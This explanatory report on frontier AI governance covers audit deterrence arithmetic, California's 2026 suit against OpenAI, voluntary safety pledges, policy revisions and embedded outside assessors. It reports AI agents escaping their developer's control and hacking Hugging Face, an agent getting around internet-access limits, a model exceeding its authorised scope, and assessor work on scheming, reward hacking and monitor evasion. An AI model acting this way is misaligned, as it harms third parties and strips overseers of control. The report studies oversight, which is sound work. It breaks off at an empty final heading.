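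*C < p × F + L*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the probability that an authority detects and penalises a breach, *F* is the fine, and *L* is the firm's other expected losses from breaking the rule, such as lost customers and lawsuits.

The EU could fine a hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to 3% of that, or €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. Suppose proper testing of a new model would cost the developer €40 million, mostly by delaying the launch, and its expected losses from skipping the tests, apart from any fine, are €5 million.

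Without an audit, there might be a 10% chance that someone notices the missing tests and a 50% chance that the authority then proves the breach and imposes a fine, so *p* is 5%. The expected cost of breaking the rule is €30 million (5% of €600 million) plus €5 million, or €35 million. That is less than €40 million, so the firm skips the tests.

Now suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding the breach, and the authority penalises two out of every three breaches that auditors find. This raises *p* to 40% and the expected cost of a breach to €245 million, so the firm runs the tests even though the fine hasn't changed. The auditor's fee doesn't affect this choice, because the firm pays it whether or not it runs the tests.

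The result depends heavily on the size of the fine, as a few variations show.

| Case | Probability of a penalty | Fine | Expected cost of a breach | Cheaper choice when compliance costs €40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, maximum EU fine | 5% | €600 million | €35 million | Break the rule |
| Audit, maximum EU fine | 40% | €600 million | €245 million | Comply |
| Audit, a tenth of the maximum | 40% | €60 million | €29 million | Break the rule |
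| Audit, fine of €1 million | 40% | €1 million | €5.4 million | Break the rule |

The third case matters because 3% is the maximum, and the Commission must set a proportionate fine that reflects how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. When firms are racing to release models, complying can also cost far more than €40 million because it can delay a release. If the delay cost a firm €500 million in sales, even the maximum fine would deter it only if *p* were above about 83%.

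The last case is close to the Illinois maximum for a first violation. Even if an auditor caught every breach and the state always imposed the full fine, the penalty would not outweigh €40 million. The state might increase the total by counting several violations, but a court would have to agree. The law is more likely to deter large developers through *L*. Suppose the audit report is public and a bad one would cost the firm €100 million in contracts. An auditor with a 60% chance of finding the breach then adds €60 million to the firm's expected losses, whether or not the Attorney General acts.

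Publication is especially important in Illinois. If redactions hide the auditor's main criticism, customers can't react to it, and the firm faces only a fine it can easily afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. A firm concerned only with money might therefore refuse the audit and pay the fine, unless it feared a court order, the larger penalty for later violations or its customers' reaction.

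Real companies do not decide exactly this way. Their managers may care about safety for its own sake, misjudge their chances of being caught, or worry more about their own careers than company profits. An audit also increases *p* only for the things it covers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has tried to penalise a frontier developer under general laws that don't require audits. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two such laws. The Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officers act against a public nuisance, broadly something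 that harms or endangers a whole community.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

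According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

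Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would keep doing so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

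Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. However, SB 53 was not written mainly for accidents like this one. A loss of control is a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 episodes might therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

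The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it named. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count differently, for instance by treating each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, counted in this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. An order to change how it tests models could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. The suit seeks to make the company set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

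The case shows that a state can bring a serious action without an AI audit law, because general consumer-protection law covers misleading assurances even if no legislator foresaw the technology behind them. Legal compulsion also seems to have helped the state get information. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, and by mid-November the state had the figure of more than 80 incidents.

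The case also shows how late and uncertain this kind of enforcement can be. The state opened its formal investigation only after Hugging Face was attacked, so *p* in the formula was low until a victim complained. Even then, the state claims, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that Bonta's office is still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

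An auditor with a right of access could have asked for the incident records without first suspecting that anything was wrong. If OpenAI did break its own monitoring policies, as the state alleges, an audit against those policies could have found the violation. But an annual audit might have taken place in January, long before the attack, or left out the environments where OpenAI tested its experimental models. An auditor also could not have made OpenAI surrender its profits or rebuild those environments, both of which the state is now asking the court to order.

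## Do voluntary commitments change what developers do?

Public documents can mislead researchers about whether a voluntary commitment changed what a developer does. Suppose two developers promise in 2023 to have outsiders red-team their models. The first has hired outside red-teamers since 2022, continues to do so and publishes a report about it. The second hires them for the first time because of the promise, but tells nobody. A researcher working from public documents would score the first as fully compliant and the second as not compliant at all, although the promise changed only what the second did.

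A company can keep a promise that didn't change what it did, and it may act on a promise without publishing anything. To find out whether a promise changed anything, a researcher would have to know what the company did before it signed, or what similar companies did without signing. Most studies of AI pledges instead compare the promises with public documents. These comparisons show how much the public can confirm, which matters because a promise that nobody can check is hard to rely on. Researchers can also look at what a company gave up to keep its promise. Delaying a product is better evidence that the promise had an effect than doing what the company would have done anyway.

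### The 2023 pledges to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. Red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its models in-house, whether it uses outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the risks the pledge names. A company got the point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording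 caused much of the disagreement. For example, nobody had defined what it takes to "protect children".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
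|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got the points automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was so broad that most constructive steps earned a point |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government-run consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government access to their models |
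| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven documented in-house testing and eight outside testing; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every named risk |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

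Every company reported its models' capabilities, the top item in the table, but they would probably have done so without a pledge, since companies like to advertise what their products can do. For protecting model weights, the bottom item, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in a chart. Some companies that scored zero develop few or no models, so they have little to protect.

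A company could also score low without having broken a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a developer has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Cohere and Stability AI earned the point for outside red-teaming but not for in-house testing, though companies that hire outsiders to attack their models very likely test them in-house too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. But they also found companies claiming too much. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

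The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. These comparisons are almost the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories are the Forum members, so they are not separate evidence that joining an industry body and signing early each improve a company's behavior. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, which is below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score does not support the idea that signing early helps.

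Forum membership isn't a convincing cause either. Only frontier developers can join, so members tend to be large companies with staff to write safety documents, and they sell the kind of model the pledge was meant for. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after signing the pledge, and may have joined because they already cared about safety standards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. To isolate the effect of membership, a researcher would need each company's scores from before it joined.

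President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, after the data ended, but this did not cancel the pledges. In February Amazon published a safety framework with nearly three pages on security. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon 33% for the security of its model weights. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 74% for its measures against theft of its models, the highest score among the twelve companies they assessed. The two teams used different criteria, so the gap doesn't measure an improvement, but it does show how quickly a score based on public documents can go out of date.

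Some of what companies promised has also become compulsory, in the European Union since 2025 and in California since January 2026. A developer that now publishes its risk assessments may be keeping its word or obeying the law, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI had the highest score for 2024, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had not pledged that such an accident would never happen, but its good public record was a poor guide to how well it could control its agents.

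### What the Seoul deadline produced

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the sixteen original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of the promise by 10 February. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's breakdown as six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

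Some companies published their frameworks late. An earlier version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven published frameworks and named seven signatories without one, including Nvidia. On a later version, Nvidia had published its framework and six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, for a total of eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

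Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework before the summit. Nine more companies did so afterwards, several of them within days of the deadline. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what developers did, since it is hard to see why those companies would all have chosen that week without it. But legislators in California and officials in Europe were working on similar requirements at the time, so a company might have wanted a framework anyway.

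Signing made no visible difference among five Chinese companies. Three signed at Seoul or later, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, and none of the five had published a framework by November 2025. The deadline may have worked mainly where customers, reporters and legislators were likely to ask about it.

A company can publish a framework and still commit to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The test was deliberately hard, since other industries have had decades to develop such practices. However, a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So at least some of the gap comes from companies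 not making commitments that others in the industry already make.

For outside audits, the range was wide.

| Company | Score for external audit | What the framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of whether the company follows its framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Outside review about once a year, of procedure only |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
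| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming with external parties |
| Microsoft | 10% | A reference to the value of learning from external review |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its policy. The G42 score needs some caution because most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They disclose this, and anyone can check the passage they quote. They also suggest that smaller developers sometimes made bolder promises than the leaders because they were under less pressure to carry them out.

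These scores, like those for internal audit, measure only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company does what its document says unless someone independent checks.

### Missing cards and falling transparency

System cards are a more direct test than frameworks because anyone can check whether a card was published when the model was released. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although it had committed in its draft framework to sharing evaluation results. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the model's card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

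Of the three cases, xAI's looks most like a broken promise. Whether the other two count depends on definitions. The 2023 pledge covered reports on significant new models, but the companies decided whether a model was significant enough and whether an experimental release counted. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first week had no safety results to read, whatever Google called the release.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more broadly, with 100 indicators ranging from training data to a model's effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100 for 13 companies. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier gain had apparently disappeared.

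But the drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's summary, explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and that it set a higher bar for several of them. That edition also added four low-scoring companies: Alibaba with 26, DeepSeek with 32, and Midjourney and xAI with 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

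Some of the remaining decline in scores reflects less disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time, while IBM and Writer improved. The stricter criteria could easily explain losses of two to six points, as at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but larger drops are harder to explain that way. OpenAI lost 14 points, Mistral lost 37, and Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

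The index also shows that outside pressure can get developers to disclose more without a law. In 2024 the team asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and those that did revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But companies were less willing to take part the next year, when only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

Forum members filled the top six places in the White House study, but the five that Wan and colleagues scored on the index all landed in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. IBM had a middling 53% in the White House study but scored 95 on the index, the highest score any company has received on it. The two studies share authors and use similar methods, so the results probably differ because the studies counted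 different things.

### Rewriting a promise under competition

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have external red-teamers test its safeguards. The final version, released in August, dropped the thresholds and replaced the testing commitment with a statement that the company "may" give outside red-teamers more detailed versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which came out between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

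xAI did not explain these changes clearly. Without an explanation, an outsider can't distinguish a company that has learned its first threshold was badly chosen from one that found the threshold inconvenient. Some frameworks also build competition into the test itself by measuring a model's danger relative to what rivals already offer. Suppose a developer will hold back only a model that adds noticeably to the risk from existing products. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, and after ten releases the industry may be somewhere that no company would have accepted in one step.

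In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, examined how companies' commitments had changed. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts", and they gave no company a grade above C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades reflect an advocacy group's view of what companies ought to do, but changes to a framework's wording are a matter of record.

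The most disputed revision is Anthropic's. Under its earlier policy, the company had committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if the safeguards were not ready. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to stop. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its rivals. The new version also separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

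Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe. Less careful companies would continue and set the pace, while the developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Stelling and colleagues contrast this revision with xAI's because Anthropic explained its reasoning publicly and at length.

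Critics replied that this reason applied from the start, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the developer at a disadvantage. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, gave this reading in its title. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, and the critics are right that the public could not rely on the pledge. Anthropic's argument is close to the usual case for regulation, which is that if no developer can stop alone without falling behind, a rule has to apply to all of them.

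Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, though, the policy had affected a product at least once. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards the policy required, including filters that block some legitimate questions along with dangerous ones. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy the same month. That revision narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered certain sophisticated insiders.

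METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so fast, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promise first has to find out which version was in force at the time.

### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always prevent frontier developers from pausing work voluntarily, as two of them did in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

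In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

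These decisions were expensive. Holding back a finished model loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up, and OpenAI was trying to raise money from investors. The decisions are strong evidence against the view that developers will never slow down unless a law makes them, but much weaker evidence that pledges work, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to act. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, senators were asking questions, and its lawyers must have been thinking about lawsuits. Its managers may also have been frightened by what they saw.

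In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This matches the company's 2025 framework, which requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as at release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 also fits the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds, but there is no public record of whether that promise influenced anyone at OpenAI.

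In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but in the summer it paused some of its work, the opposite of what its written commitments would have suggested. The pauses were short and the companies chose their scope, so they are little evidence of whether a developer would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it. The public mostly has to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped and when they started again.

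### A comparison from the chemical industry

Researchers have better evidence on an older voluntary programme. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry's reputation collapsed. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, which its members had to adopt. In the programme's first decade, however, the association did not require outside audits and had no record of expelling members that ignored the codes.

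Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Their data came from a federal register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, and covered several thousand chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business, and compared that with what the plant had reported. This let them see whether members or non-members were improving faster.

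King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up improvement among its members, who improved more slowly than non-members. Those that joined tended to be dirtier firms, which might have valued the programme's good name most. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the work to others.

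The evidence from the chemical industry is mixed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the programme reduced accidents at participating firms' plants. Firms may have cared more about preventing accidents, which cost them money, than about reducing pollution, which mostly harms their neighbours. For AI, this suggests that a pledge might do more to prevent agents from damaging the developer's own systems than to prevent models from helping a stranger build a weapon.

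The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a few frontier developers, watched closely by reporters, may find it harder to hide behind one another than hundreds of chemical firms did. The study's method matters as much as its result. King and Lenox could judge a voluntary programme only because a law required every plant to report the same figures, whether or not its owner had joined.

### What a better study would need

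A promise to produce a specific document by a deadline led most signatories of the Seoul AI commitments to publish one. Companies have also missed or rewritten promises without any known legal penalty. No study has yet shown whether a pledge made a developer test its models more thoroughly.

Researchers could estimate the White House Accord's effect by comparing the six companies that signed it with Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the meeting but did not sign. They could measure, for example, how much time each company gives outside assessors with new models before release. In an invented example, signatories allowed an average of 8 business days before the Accord and 15 after it, while the two non-signatories went from 6 days to 10. Because the non-signatories added four days without signing, three days is a better estimate of the Accord's effect than the signatories' full increase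 of seven.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Accord, and there are reasons to doubt that. The signatories may have signed because they were already planning to hire auditors. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first deadline under the Accord, and it may affect some companies more than others. Microsoft has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for outside evaluators in many cases, and Meta has not. With only eight companies, one unusual release could change the result, so the researcher would need figures for many models over several years, starting well before September 2026.

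The researcher would also have to choose the measure in advance and get the same information from every company about when outsiders received the model, which version they had, how long they kept it and what they could publish. California already requires large developers to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. This requirement applies whether or not a company signed the Accord, much as the register of toxic releases covered both members and non-members of Responsible Care. But California doesn't require a common format, so a statement that outside experts tested the model could refer to four days of testing or to forty.

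Even good figures on access would not show why a company acted. To find out, someone would need to read the company's records of decisions about releases and pauses, and check whether the people deciding discussed the pledge or only the lawsuit. The same records would help to judge newer promises, such as OpenAI's pledge in September to let outside assessors work inside the company.

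## How much outside assessors may see, and what they have found

Outside assessors can judge only what a developer lets them see. For years, developers mostly showed them a model shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let assessors work inside their offices, but on very different terms. An "embedded assessor" may now be able to look through much of a company's internal material, or may be allowed to speak only to staff on an approved list.

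### What each grade of access can show

Access to a frontier developer comes in roughly five grades.

| Grade | What the assessor can do | What the assessor can largely rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as any customer does | Faults that ordinary use soon reveals | Filters may hide what the model itself can do |
| Early access by query | Send questions to unreleased models, sometimes with the filters off | That the model readily shows a dangerous ability | The questions may not bring out the ability |
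| Internals and fine-tuning | Examine the model's calculations and train it further | Many abilities that the model does not readily show | The company may train or use its models carelessly |
| Documents and staff | Read test records and interview people | That the company's account contradicts the records it supplied | The assessor may not know what else to ask for |
| Employee-like access | Search internal systems and talk to staff without asking each time | Many problems that nobody listed beforehand | Staff may hide things, or the assessor may run out of time |

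OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models, which assessors can query. For GPT-5, outside assessors examined offensive cybersecurity, deception and the model's ability to work unaided for long periods, among other things.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that assessors need more than "black-box" access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs but not see what happens in between. Assessors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If they send 3,000 requests and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of requests.) If customers send ten million such requests a day, the model could still fail almost 10,000 times daily.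 The estimate also doesn't apply to requests of a different kind, such as those from an attacker who has spent months looking for a weakness.

An assessor who can see a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. They may also learn why the model failed. An assessor who doesn't know why will struggle to tell whether the developer has fixed the cause or only blocked the examples in the assessor's report.

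Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more, can help assessors find hidden abilities. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of hard biology questions correctly. It may not know the other answers, or safety training may have taught it to withhold them. The assessor fine-tunes it on a few hundred answers to other questions, and its score rises to 70%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, which means it probably had the ability already. If the score stays near 20%, the assessor has better evidence that the model lacks the ability, though still no proof.

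Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, partly because these show where to look for problems. But auditors who have to request a document must first know that it exists, and employee-like access is supposed to remove some of that difficulty. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also said there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

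METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also wanted outsiders to run their own experiments on unreleased models, ideally with access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). It wanted to find out the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. An assessor who can't rerun part of the training or use the company's simulation tools would have to rely on the developer for much of the answer.

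More access also gives assessors more to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He welcomed Anthropic's decision but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest goes unexamined. Even so, six people could probably establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported, though they could not personally check that none of its agents had misbehaved in the past year.

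### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced three tiers of outside assessor on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Assessors in the top tier also get employee-like access, and METR is the only one so far.

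Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the assessors may also work with its rivals, but says it will generally try to share details when they really matter, after internal approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This makes leaks less likely, but also means few people at METR can check the team's reasoning.

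OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

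METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought this looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it is mainly giving the developer extra expertise, which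 the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation.

The terms for METR at Anthropic, and for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, are the easiest to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026; OpenAI must approve the staff |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert alignment or controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
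| Material | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data, training records and model versions relevant to the four claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Choice of staff to interview | Employees may share freely outside the excluded subjects | OpenAI selects them; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves them in advance |
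| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

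UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce from outside because a damaging training record may also be a trade secret, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's motive for withholding the record without seeing it.

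Apollo can't publish what it hears in conversation, such as an engineer mentioning over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. This prevents one person's mistaken memory from becoming a published finding, but it could also let OpenAI keep a true account out of the report. If OpenAI confirms a statement that later proves false, the company can't blame the engineer. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

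The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would test at least one such model but publish findings only about released ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one, the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the whole report, while the public would learn only that the tests worked on the released models. The withheld finding could matter more, given the risks of internal use.

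Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged material and model architecture could also matter. After an accident, a company often asks its lawyers to lead the investigation, which can make the most informative account of it privileged. Architecture may be relevant because many safeguards depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, METR would need to know.

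These terms were negotiated, and no law required either company to agree to them. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### What Altman had promised

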